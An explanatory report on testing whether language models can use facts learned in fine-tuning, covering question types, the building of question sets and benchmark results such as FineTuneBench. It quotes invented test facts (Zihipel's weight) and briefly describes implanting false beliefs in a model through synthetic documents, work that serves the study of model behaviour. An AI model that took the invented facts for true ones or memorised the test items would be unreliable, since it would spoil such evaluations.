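# Testing whether a language model can use facts learned in fine-tuning: paraphrased, secondary and comparison questions

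## What it means for a model to learn a fact from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller set of texts or question-answer pairs. Companies and researchers use it, among other things, to teach a model new facts, such as details of a new product, a changed medical guideline, or news from after the end of its original training data. Asking the training questions again is a weak test of whether the model has learned these facts, because it can repeat an answer word for word and still fail when the question is reworded or asks for a simple consequence of the fact. Evaluators therefore test the model with held-out questions, which they keep out of the training data.

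An injected fact is one that is new to the model and meant to be learned through fine-tuning. For example, *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a question set for testing commercial fine-tuning services, includes an invented person named Zihipel who weighs 189 pounds. Because the name is a random string, Zihipel's weight was not in any model's earlier training data, so any knowledge of it must come from the fine-tuning.

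### What training does to the weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The result depends on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training runs real text through the model and measures, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that does come next. This measure is the loss:

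loss = −log p(next token | all tokens before it)

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* describes the rest of the procedure. An algorithm averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates a small change to each weight that would lower that average, and applies the changes. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure on the new data.

Suppose the data contain the sentence "Zihipel weighs 189 pounds", and "189" is one token. If the model at first gives "189" a probability of 0.01 after the words "Zihipel weighs", the loss on that token is about 4.6. After more passes through the data, the probability may be 0.99 and the loss 0.01, so the model completes the sentence correctly almost every time.

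But the loss measures only how well the model predicts one continuation of one exact run of words, and many different settings of the parameters would lower it equally well. With some settings, the model can use Zihipel's weight wherever the name appears. With others, it produces "189" after "Zihipel weighs" and after hardly anything else. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, describe repetition as a further problem, because a model that sees identical text on every pass can fit surface patterns in the wording, and each pass strengthens them. In an example from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town but be unable to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?"

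Longer training on the same sentence may or may not help. At a probability of 0.99, almost no loss remains, so further training barely changes the weights. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the model in its experiments could only ever recite some facts, although others became usable some time after the model had memorised them.

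### Pairs, documents and adapters

The two main forms of new data are question-answer pairs, such as "What is the weight of Zihipel in pounds?" with the answer "189", and documents, such as a short biography that mentions the weight. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) gives equations for both kinds of training. Training on raw documents computes the loss on every token, while training with a prompt and a target masks the prompt and computes the loss only on the target. The model therefore sees the question about Zihipel as context but isn't trained to predict it.

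The documents used for fine-tuning can be real or generated. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned one model on Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, including a heat wave in Southeast Asia, and then asked it for single facts, such as the heat index in a Philippine town. In synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model writes many documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, generated documents in the form of academic papers, news articles, textbooks and other genres. For a single claim, they trained on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

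The format of the training data determines which test questions are new to the model. A model trained on question-answer pairs has already seen the direct question, which asks for the fact in the form used in training, along with its answer. A model trained on documents has learned the fact as a sentence to complete, so even the plainest question about Zihipel's weight changes the form. Training on pairs also teaches the expected style of answer, and *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that this makes it hard to separate better knowledge from better-fitting answers. For example, a model that has learned to reply with a bare number will look better on any test that expects one.

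There is also a choice about which weights to change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights as they were and trains a small set of extra ones, an adapter. Where the original model has a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here B is a d_out × r matrix, A is an r × d_in matrix, α is a fixed scale, and the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries; with r = 16, its adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many.

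A LoRA adapter is small, but it has plenty of room for the number of facts in most of these tests. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random token sequences and found that they store roughly 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Even a rank-1 adapter on a model with half a billion parameters held over a million bits, while a fact with 256 possible values, such as an object's weight, takes eight. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Full fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem of using facts either. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found that with both methods, when the training text merely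 repeated a fact, the model could state it more often than use it.

### In the weights or in the prompt

A model can also be given a fact without training, by writing "Zihipel weighs 189 pounds" in the prompt before the question. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without the fact.

Models tend to use a fact more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when it is only in the weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" and fails to answer "Who is A's son?", though models readily answer such questions when the statement is in the prompt. A model can draw on any word of a statement in its prompt while working out the answer, but if the fact is only in its weights, the wording of the question has to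 trigger recall.

Evaluators use this difference in a check called the fact-in-prompt control, in which the original model answers the same held-out question with the fact supplied in the prompt. If it still gets "Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?" wrong, then the question is bad or the model cannot compare numbers, and the fine-tuning is not the cause. If the original model gets the question right and the fine-tuned model does not, the problem is how the fact went into the weights.

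### Seven questions about one fact

Some types of question need more than one fact. Suppose the training data also included the facts that Tobameqem, a second invented person, weighs 160 pounds and that Zihipel is Tobameqem's doctor.

| Type | Example | Right answer | What the model must do beyond repeating "189" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | What is the weight of Zihipel in pounds? | 189 | Nothing, if this is the trained question. |
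| Paraphrased | How many pounds would a scale show if Zihipel stepped on it? | 189 | It must reach the fact from words that did not lead to it in training. |
| Contrast | What is the age of Zihipel in years? | Zihipel's age, or "I don't know" if the training data never gave it | It must let the few changed words override a well-practised answer. |
| Reversed | Which of the invented people weighs 189 pounds? | Zihipel | It must go from the weight to the name, when training only ever went from the name to the weight. |
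| Secondary | Is Zihipel over 150 pounds? | Yes | It must retrieve a number that the question does not ask for and compare it with 150. |
| Comparison | Is Zihipel heavier than Tobameqem? | Yes | It must retrieve two weights from separate training examples and compare them. |
| Chained | How many pounds does Tobameqem's doctor weigh? | 189 | It must first work out who the doctor is, and then retrieve that person's weight. |

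The direct, secondary and comparison questions come from Wu and colleagues, and the rest follow the same pattern. The chained question has the same answer as the direct one, but it doesn't mention Zihipel, the name paired with that answer in training. The model has to supply this unstated middle entity, called the bridge.

A person's weight is hard to ask about in reverse. Many people weigh 189 pounds, so a question about who weighs that much must be limited to a named group in which only one person does. Facts that identify one person, such as being the director of a particular film, are easier to reverse.

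### What "internalised" means

Wu and colleagues describe their secondary and comparison questions as a test of whether a model can "internalize" a fact as well as memorise a question with its answer. Slocum and colleagues measure how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. Similarly, we can reasonably say that a model has internalised an injected fact when it can use that fact across wordings and tasks as well as it can use a fact it already held.

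A fact learned in fine-tuning only needs to be as usable as a well-established fact from pretraining. A model that has learned the height of Mount Everest can usually also answer whether it exceeds 8,000 metres and whether it is higher than K2. If the model fails an unusual question about Everest, failing the same question about Zihipel doesn't count against the fine-tuning. The Everest fact has to be well established because pretraining alone does not make a fact usable. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies that gave each person's details in a single fixed wording, and those models largely failed to answer questions about the details even after separate training in question answering. Comparison with a fact stored that badly would make the standard far too low.

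Internalisation in this sense comes in degrees and can vary between tasks. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the same law as an error when told to criticise a text. In such a case, there is no single fact of the matter about whether the model "really" believes the claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a practical definition, in which a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. The paper studies facts given in the prompt, and it counts an answer that agrees with the fact but attributes it to "the provided facts" as a failure, because the model is then treating the fact as something it was given.

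No single type of question can show whether a model has learned a fact, because the model can answer correctly without knowing the fact or incorrectly despite knowing it. A paraphrase may share enough words with the trained question to trigger the trained answer. A model biased towards "yes" will answer "Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?" correctly whatever it has learned. A model may get the comparison question wrong because it didn't learn enough about Tobameqem, even if it learned the fact about Zihipel. The evidence is stronger when a model does well on several types of question that have different shortcuts, and does better than it did before fine-tuning.

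### Written reasoning

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is known as chain of thought. This changes what a held-out question tests. A model that has to answer "Is Zihipel heavier than Tobameqem?" immediately must retrieve both weights and compare them within the computation that produces a single word. If it can reason in writing first, it can state that Zihipel weighs 189 pounds and that Tobameqem weighs 160, in sentences close to ones from training. It then only has to compare two numbers it has already written, much as in the fact-in-prompt control. A correct answer in this case shows that the model can recite the right facts without being asked for them and reason from them, but not whether it could have used them without writing them out.

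Prompting a model to write out its reasoning can greatly raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the type of question. Dai and colleagues report that, for one model with seven billion parameters, such a prompt raised accuracy on chained questions from 12% to 39% but cut it from 77% to 40% on questions about which item two facts had in common.

Any report of a score must therefore state whether the test allowed written reasoning. O'Neill and colleagues turned it off in their main experiments, while Sutradhar and Roger left it on for all their belief measurements, so equal scores from the two studies would not mean the same thing. The wording of the prompt also matters, because telling a model with no separate reasoning phase to reply in one word prevents written reasoning as surely as a setting that disables it.

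## How a question set is built from the facts

Evaluators usually build a question set in seven steps. They choose facts the model doesn't know, check that it fails on them before fine-tuning, write the direct questions, derive the other types, remove faulty questions, confirm that a model can answer the rest when it has the facts, and choose a way to grade the answers. A mistake at any step can look like a success or a failure of the fine-tuning.

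### Choosing the facts

Invented facts, such as Zihipel's weight, are the safest choice, but they can still clash with real ones. An invented athlete cannot win a championship whose real winner is well known. Zhao and colleagues modelled their fictional people, companies and species on real ones from short Wikipedia articles, then audited them for conflicts with the real world, which cut each category from 100 entities to 20. They also wrote the facts in pairs, only one of which could be true. An invented referee, for instance, issued either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career. The two numbers are equally plausible, so a model cannot score well by guessing sensibly.

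Events from after the end of the model's training data give more natural text, but an article about a 2024 storm also contains plenty of older facts. To pick out the new facts in their Wikipedia experiment, Zhao and colleagues told a language model that they had met a supposed time traveller from 2023 with perfect knowledge of weather and sport, and asked it for facts in the article that would catch this person out. Last year's news also can't be used to test a newer model whose training data includes it, whereas a script can generate more invented people at any time.

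Evaluators can also alter a fact that the model has already learned. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) includes a rewritten text in which Apple's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange under the symbol APL. (They really trade on Nasdaq, as AAPL.) The grader in that study sorts answers by whether they agree with the training text, the original fact, or neither. A right-or-wrong score would not distinguish a model that training left unchanged from one that lost the old fact without learning the new one.

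### Testing the model before fine-tuning

If evaluators don't test a model before fine-tuning, they can't tell how much of its final score comes from what it already knew. That earlier knowledge can also leave little room for improvement, as *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows. One of its test sets came from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions written by people. Answers were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right answer comes first in a list, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. Two models scored 0.392 and 0.500 before any training, and only 0.487 and 0.588 with the source text available. That left less than 0.1 for any training method to add, and the methods scored almost the same on these questions.

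Failing the test doesn't prove that a fact is new to the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, built a question set called WikiDYK from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered 1.9% of the plain questions about facts from 2022 to 2025. But it answered only 12% of those from 2004 and under 4% of those from 2009, which had been public for well over a decade. Some of these facts may have been in its training data in a form that it could not recall. O'Neill and colleagues note from earlier work that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than knowledge they already contain, so a set of half-known facts would make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. The evaluator therefore also needs evidence from outside the model, such as a date or a random name, that the facts are new.

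Using altered facts also requires checking that the model gives the old answer before fine-tuning. Otherwise, the fine-tuning has no old answer to replace.

Evaluators should test the model separately on secondary and comparison questions before training. A model with no information about Zihipel will answer "Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?" correctly about half the time if it guesses between yes and no. Evaluators should record that score and keep all the questions. If they deleted the ones the model got right, the score before training would be zero, and a model that learned nothing but guessed again could appear to have improved by 50 points.

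### Writing the direct questions and deriving the rest

A direct question has to make sense to someone who has never seen the source. QASPER, a set of human-written questions about research papers, includes "how are rare words defined?", which nobody can answer without knowing the paper it refers to. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* added the title of the relevant paper to such questions. When a language model writes the questions, the prompt can prevent this problem. The prompts in *Inject, Align, Recover* require each question to name its subject and forbid words such as "this" and "above", and a further step checks that the question stands on its own.

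A question should also have one right answer. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, built millions of questions from Wikidata, a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object. They kept only relations that lead from a subject to a single object, which would include "place of birth" but exclude "child". Even then, an answer can become outdated. One of their examples asks for the birthplace of the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship, and the answer given is Bordères, the birthplace of François Bayrou. Bayrou left office in September 2025, so a question about an office-holder needs a date.

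Evaluators generate the other question types with templates or a language model. A template such as "Is [name] over 150 pounds?" gives complete control, because a script can fill in the name and compute the right answer from the stored weight. Dhankhar and colleagues used templates for chains of up to four facts. They tried over 400 candidate wordings by hand and assigned one to each of the database's 822 relations. But every question about a relation then sounds alike, and a model can adapt to the wording, so Dhankhar and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrase part of the test set.

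A language model can write more varied and natural questions, but it can also change the meaning, give away the answer, or write a question with several right answers. If it writes the training text and the questions in the same call, it may also repeat phrases from the text in the questions. O'Neill and colleagues generated the facts, training examples and questions in separate calls for their set of five question types.

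### Removing faulty questions

Many machine-written questions have to be discarded. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a language model wrote several types of question for each of about 5,000 facts from Wikipedia. A second model with access to web search then removed 10.6% of the direct questions as vague or open to several answers. Reversed questions were much harder to write. Generation eliminated 31.5% of the facts, partly because the model was allowed to refuse when it could only produce a trivial question, and filtering removed another 13.1%. In the end, 2,200 facts had all five types of question. Requiring every type for every fact makes scores on the types comparable, but it favours facts that are easy to ask about.

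Human reviewers reject a similar share of items. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two authors audited 690 test items that models had helped prepare and accepted 462, about two thirds. A later round removed five more.

A held-out question can also leak, which means that the training data already contain the question or the conclusion it asks for. A leaked paraphrase tests only whether the model can recite its training data, and a leaked secondary question becomes a direct question. Wu and colleagues print an example in which the "rephrased" question about Zihipel's weight is identical to the trained one, yet GPT-4o answers 189 to one and 126 to the other. This may be a misprint, since the trained question about weight starts with "How many pounds does" elsewhere in the paper. Automatically comparing the training and test questions would catch exact copies but not close ones.

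### Confirming that the questions are answerable

The fact-in-prompt control is part of building the question set and comes before any fine-tuning. It tests whether the model can answer each question when the prompt supplies the fact it needs, or both facts for a comparison question. Without the control, a wrong answer caused by a flawed question would count as a failure to learn.

Zhao and colleagues used the control as a filter. They had the model attempt each test task five times with the facts in the prompt, and kept the task only if all five attempts succeeded. This rule is strict, since a task that the model gets right 80% of the time passes only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and a yes-or-no question that it answers by guessing passes one time in 32. Their fine-tuned models still did poorly on tasks that required reasoning with the new facts, and the filter makes flawed questions an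 unlikely explanation.

The control can also show the best score to expect from a fine-tuned model. O'Neill and colleagues kept questions that the original model sometimes missed. They reported that, under lenient grading, this model scored 4% without the fact and 91% with it. A fine-tuned model that scores 80% on those questions is therefore close to the limit.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) combines the test for prior knowledge with the test for answerability. Its purpose is to produce training tasks from altered public documents, but the same check would work for held-out questions. A language model answers each question once with the document and once from memory, and a second model marks both answers against a list of criteria. If p₊ is the share of criteria met with the document and p₋ the share met without it, the question stays only if

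p₊ ≥ 0.60, p₋ ≤ 0.30 and p₊ − p₋ ≥ 0.40.

The third condition removes borderline cases. A question with p₊ = 0.62 and p₋ = 0.28 meets the first two but fails the third, because the document makes too little difference. The check rejected 32.5% of the generated samples. For each one, the system wrote a new question, taking into account the reason for the rejection, and discarded the new question if it also failed.

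Evaluators should run the control on the same model they will fine-tune. A larger model's answers can show that a question makes sense, but not that a small model can compare two numbers.

### Choosing a grader

The simplest grader looks for the expected answer in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues did this and also computed token F1, which combines precision (the share of the output's words that belong to the answer) with recall (the share of the answer's words that appear in the output):

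F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One of their models answered "AI expert Tess Posner" where the answer key has "Tess Posner". The string search counts this as correct. The F1 score is 0.67, because recall is 1 but only two of the model's four words are in the key. A correct answer in different words, such as "a woman's" for "female", fails on both measures.

Evaluators can instead have a language model judge whether an answer has the right meaning, as most of the studies here do. Which answers count as correct then depends on the judge's instructions. O'Neill and colleagues had their judge apply both a strict and a lenient standard, because the model being tested can state the right fact without answering the question. For code, evaluators can run the program and see whether it works.

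Instead of reading the model's answers, another method computes the probability that the model assigns to each of several possible answers and takes the highest as its choice. This suits small models that rarely produce a clean answer. *New News* (2025), which tests models on invented news, rejects the method on the grounds that these probabilities depend on irrelevant details of wording and measure how familiar a string is, rather than whether the model could work out the answer and state it.

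### New facts in commercial models

Wu and colleagues at Stanford University released *FineTuneBench* in November 2024 to test whether the fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google could teach models new facts. It contains 625 training questions and 1,075 test questions in four datasets, two for new facts and two for changes to existing ones.

The news dataset began with about 2,000 Associated Press articles from September 2024. GPT-4o wrote a question and answer for each, checked in a second pass that the question was self-contained and the fact new, and then tried to answer the question. Wu and colleagues removed the questions it got right, which left 277. For each of these, they made a paraphrase and a contrast question, in which the date was moved into the future so that the model should decline to answer. The paraphrase test also used a different system prompt (the general instruction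 that precedes a question). The training prompt limited replies to a short phrase, and the paraphrase prompt did not. A failure could therefore come from the changed prompt as well as from the new wording.

For the dataset of fictional people, a script generated 25 profiles with random names. Each profile gave a weight, height, age, occupation, favourite colour and city, all drawn at random from realistic ranges. Each of the resulting 150 facts had a direct question, a paraphrased question, a yes-or-no secondary question, and a comparison question that paired it with a fact about someone else. For example, Labigih Surubadew weighs 129 pounds and Faqapi Lasufodu weighs 195, so one comparison question is "Is Labigih heavier than Faqapi?". The printed profile uses full names throughout, so this question changes the form of the names as well as the task.

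The medical dataset has 125 real changes to clinical guidelines. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each into a direct question and a clinical vignette, a short description of a patient for whom the change matters. One change lowered the minimum age for the narcolepsy drug pitolisant from 18 to 6. The direct question asks for the minimum age, while the vignette describes a seven-year-old with narcolepsy and asks whether the drug is an option. Most vignettes are what this report calls secondary questions.

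For the code dataset, Claude renamed a function or class in each of 200 files from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. For instance, LogisticRegressionCV became CrossValidatedLogisticRegression. The direct question asks for the name, and the test question asks for a line of code that uses it. Before training, Wu and colleagues kept only code questions whose old answer the model knew, and only medical questions on which it did not already follow the new guideline. They then sampled 50 from each dataset.

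They fine-tuned three OpenAI models and two Google models with the services' default settings, for up to 30 passes through the new facts and up to 20 through the updates. GPT-4o graded the answers and accepted some correct replies that exact matching would have missed, such as an answer that a model repeated without stopping. The table gives each model's best score over all training lengths, in percent. An arrow separates the scores before and after fine-tuning.

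| Dataset and question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News, direct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News, paraphrased | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| News, date changed | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| People, direct | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| People, paraphrased | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| People, secondary | 38 → 45 | 63 → 54 | 57 → 61 | 54 → 58 | 61 → 59 |
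| People, comparison | 37 → 30 | 35 → 29 | 34 → 39 | 36 → 31 | 35 → 33 |
| Medical, direct | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
| Medical, vignette | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |
| Code, direct | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Code, writing | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The OpenAI models recited nearly all of the new facts and new code names, but fewer of the medical changes. Their scores on paraphrased questions ranged from 19% to 98%. GPT-4o mini had the smallest drop from direct to paraphrased questions in both datasets of new facts. When the date in a question was changed, the models nearly always still gave the trained answer. For example, one model had learned that the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game in September 2024 was 103 degrees, and it gave the same answer for a date in 2030.

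A model can recite a fact without using it, as individual answers show. GPT-4o learned that the age threshold for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75 for adults without other conditions. When asked about a healthy woman of 72, it recommended the vaccine and cited the old threshold of 60. It also learned that the function chi2 had been renamed chi_squared, but then wrote code that called chi2_stat.

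Wu and colleagues summarise these results as averages of 37% for new facts and 19% for updates. These averages cover all five models but only the paraphrased, vignette and code-writing questions. The same calculation for the three OpenAI models alone gives about 60% and 25%.

The paper's text and tables are inconsistent in a few places. Wu and colleagues write that no model improved on comparison questions, but their table shows GPT-4o rising from 34% to 39%, a difference of seven or eight questions out of 150. They write that they used 50 of the news questions, but the dataset table lists 150. The correct number is probably 50, because the news scores are all even percentages and each of 50 questions would be worth two percentage points. They also attribute the 22% score on vignettes to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the results table lists it under Gemini 1.5 Flash.

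Wu and colleagues don't report two steps of the construction. They give no fact-in-prompt control, so the paper doesn't show how many comparison questions the models would have answered correctly with both weights in the prompt. They also give no vignette scores from before training, so it is hard to know how much of GPT-4o mini's 54% came from the fine-tuning.

To see whether the form of the training data was to blame, they trained the OpenAI models on the news facts in four formats:

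- the direct question, with the answer as the target;
- the fact as a sentence with the answer masked, and the missing words as the target;
- the whole fact as the target, after an instruction to learn it;
- the whole fact as the target, with no instruction.

Direct questions worked best. Masked sentences came next, with averages of 40% on the original questions, 25% on paraphrases and 4.7% on changed dates.

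*FineTuneBench* appears to have no later version and no published rerun on newer models, so its results describe services and models from 2024. The University of Cambridge's course page *Finetuning an OpenAI model* reuses the medical dataset for teaching. The closest thing to a second test of the Google models is a study by Zhao and colleagues, who also fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. Training on question-answer pairs worked well in their experiments, and models that were also tested on such pairs scored highest. They used about 10,000 characters of training text per fact, compared with one short pair in *FineTuneBench*, and often taught only 20 facts at a time. Gemini's near-zero scores in *FineTuneBench* therefore reflect the way the facts were taught, not a general inability to learn them. Many of Gemini's replies about the fictional people were refusals that said no such person was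 known.

For code, *NovelAPIBench* (2026) builds its tests around library functions that the particular model under study does not know. It runs the code the model writes to find out where the use of a function fails.

### Blind and informed attempts

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents and built the questions from those documents. GPT-4o first wrote 100 short premises for fictional events and expanded each into a sheet of names, places and dates. It then wrote 15 documents from each sheet, in five styles including news reports, blog posts and corporate manuals. Finally, it wrote five questions from each document, for a total of 7,500 questions.

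GPT-4o then attempted each question twice, once seeing only the question (the blind attempt) and once also seeing the source document (the informed attempt). A correct blind answer means a model can guess or work out the answer without having read the document. A wrong informed answer suggests that the question is unclear or its answer key is wrong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept questions that GPT-4o failed in the blind attempt and removed exact duplicates, which left 3,036 questions.

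They recorded how GPT-4o did on each question with the document open but did not filter on those results, so some questions it had missed stayed in the test. Removing duplicate questions also left some duplicate answers. For example, "Lake Ypsilon" answers both a question about the first pilot test of a protocol and one about the first use of a sound-absorbing moat.

Converting the questions to multiple choice caused the most instructive problem. For each question, a small model picked three wrong options from the answers to the other questions, based on whether they matched the right answer's grammatical form. The results were often absurd. A question about who discovered a phenomenon called the Waterfall Whisper had the options "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles". "Western and Eastern" was an option for nearly a third of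 the questions. Other lists had two defensible answers, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity".

Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept a third of the events out of training so they could compare scores on events the model had and had not seen. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about events it had trained on, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about events it had never seen. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from something other than learning the facts, perhaps from picking up the general style of the fictional documents and their names. Training on ordinary web text alone did not produce the gain. Without the unseen events for comparison, the 13-point rise would have looked like successful learning. Any evaluator who trains a model on documents can add the same safeguard by setting aside some of the facts.

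In a newer version of the multiple-choice questions, a stronger model writes the wrong options while looking at the source document. A model then attempts each question four times blind and four times informed. Repeated attempts matter more here than with open questions, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

### Questions from real facts

WikiDYK takes its facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column instead of using invented text. Wikipedia's editors choose about ten facts a day for the column from new or greatly expanded articles, and each entry has one name in bold. For example, the song title "Gold Digger" is in bold in an entry about how Kanye West first wrote the song's chorus from a female point of view. Zhang and colleagues collected 12,290 of these facts and had language models turn them into 77,180 questions of five types.

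| WikiDYK's name | What the question asks in this example | Closest type in this report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Which song's chorus did West first write from a female point of view? | Direct |
| Generality | From whose point of view did he first write the chorus of "Gold Digger"? | Direct, about another part of the fact |
| Paraphrase | The reliability question in other words | Paraphrased |
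| Portability | The reliability question, with West described but not named | Chained |
| Locality | Which artist fits a description of West? | None; it tests whether older knowledge survives |

The portability questions have a weakness. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to replace one name in the original question with a description, but the other clues stayed in place. The "Gold Digger" question still mentions a chorus from a female perspective, so if the model being tested has linked this detail to the song, it can answer without working out who the artist is.

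Zhang and colleagues also tested untrained models with three retrieved Wikipedia articles in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 26% of the reliability questions, up from 1.9%. This is a weaker check than putting the fact itself in the prompt. The retrieval system may have fetched the wrong articles, so the result doesn't show how many of the questions are answerable.

After training on all the facts 1,000 times each with ordinary next-word prediction, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 1.5% on reliability questions. It scored 6.9% when trained instead on generated question-answer pairs, and 16.1% when trained to fill in missing words. Google's Flan-T5, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, scored 46.1% with the fill-in method. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lead to its architecture, which processes the words on both sides of a gap, though they caution that the models also differ in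 their original training. Flan-T5 scored only 3.9% on portability questions.

The number of facts also affects the results. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B, another small Google model, on different numbers of facts and always tested it on the first 100. After training on only those 100, it correctly answered 75% of the reliability questions and 51% of the portability questions. These scores fell to 25% and 7% when it was trained on 3,500 facts.

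## Paraphrased questions, and near copies with a different answer

A paraphrased question tests whether the model learned to associate the answer with the person and the attribute, such as Zihipel and weight, or only with the exact wording used in training.

A model that replied "189" to everything containing the name Zihipel would also answer every paraphrase correctly. Evaluators therefore pair paraphrases with contrast questions, which have a different correct answer.

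### Degrees of rewording

Paraphrases of the same trained question can differ from it a little or a lot.

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Word order | In pounds, what is the weight of Zihipel? |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | How heavy is Zihipel, in pounds? |
| The name of the subject | How many pounds does Tobameqem's doctor weigh? |
| The prompt or answer format | The trained question, with a new instruction to reply in a full sentence |

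Replacing the subject's name with a description gives a true paraphrase only if the model already knows whom or what the description fits. For example, "the capital of France" can safely replace "Paris", but "Tobameqem's doctor" turns the question into a chained one, because the model must first work out who the doctor is.

Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, measured how accuracy falls as the wording moves away from the training text. They trained RoBERTa-base, an early model that fills in blanks, on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O" and 100,000 of the form "S died in O", where S is a person and O a place. Once it could complete 98% of them, they asked for the same birthplaces in other forms. Accuracy fell to 95% with an added ellipsis and to about 90% with an added exclamation mark. It was 32% when they phrased the request as a question and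 20% on "S is from O", though some of that last drop may reflect the difference in meaning, since people are not always from where they were born. Several other forms, including ones with parentheses or misleading extra words, scored between 3% and 13%.

They also calculated how far the model's internal representation of each rewording was from that of the trained form. The correlation between this distance and accuracy was −0.68, so the model tended to do worse on rewordings whose representations were further from the trained form's.

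Models also do worse on reworded questions about things they learned in pretraining. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, gave six models 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on paraphrases, and 54.5% when the question described its subject instead of naming it. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost 14 points on the paraphrases, while GPT-4o gained nine, perhaps because GPT-4o had written them. The averages are rough, since the paper's breakdown by school subject gives 66.0% for the original questions instead of 61.5%. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the drop to the models having seen the exam questions in pretraining. If that is right, the models had in effect been trained on the original questions, and the result is weaker evidence about ordinary knowledge.

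In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) kept more of the test fixed by having two language models reword only the question, not the answer options. Choi tested each wording with the options in eight different orders, and Llama-3.1-8B counted as right on a wording only if it chose the right option in all eight. By this standard, it was right on some wordings but not others for about 24% of roughly 13,000 general-knowledge questions. The standard is strict because one wrong answer in 24 attempts is enough to make a question count as inconsistent, and the order of the options could cause that error. Evaluators can run the same test on paraphrased questions about well-established facts, so that they don't count the model's ordinary inconsistency against the injected facts.

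### Changing the wording and the format together

If a test changes the prompt or answer format as well as the wording of a question, a failure is hard to interpret. For example, the paraphrased news questions in *FineTuneBench* came with a new system prompt and lacked the "Question" and "Answer" labels that had surrounded the trained questions.

The trained question about the 103-degree baseball game at Dodger Stadium began "How many degrees Fahrenheit was the first-pitch temperature". The paraphrase, which began "What was the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit for the first pitch", was only slightly different, but GPT-4o replied with a full sentence that gave the temperature as 93 degrees. The error could have come from the new wording, the new system prompt, the missing labels, or the dozen or so words that the model wrote before the number.

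Testing changes to the wording and the prompt separately would show which one matters. Suppose a model scores 100% with the trained wording and prompt, 90% when only the wording changes, 60% when only the prompt changes, and 55% when both change. The prompt then accounts for most of the loss, but an evaluator who compared only the first and last scores would attribute the whole 45-point drop to the wording. Wu and colleagues expected scores to depend on how much a question differs from the original, but they did not measure this.

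### Where the model stores the answer

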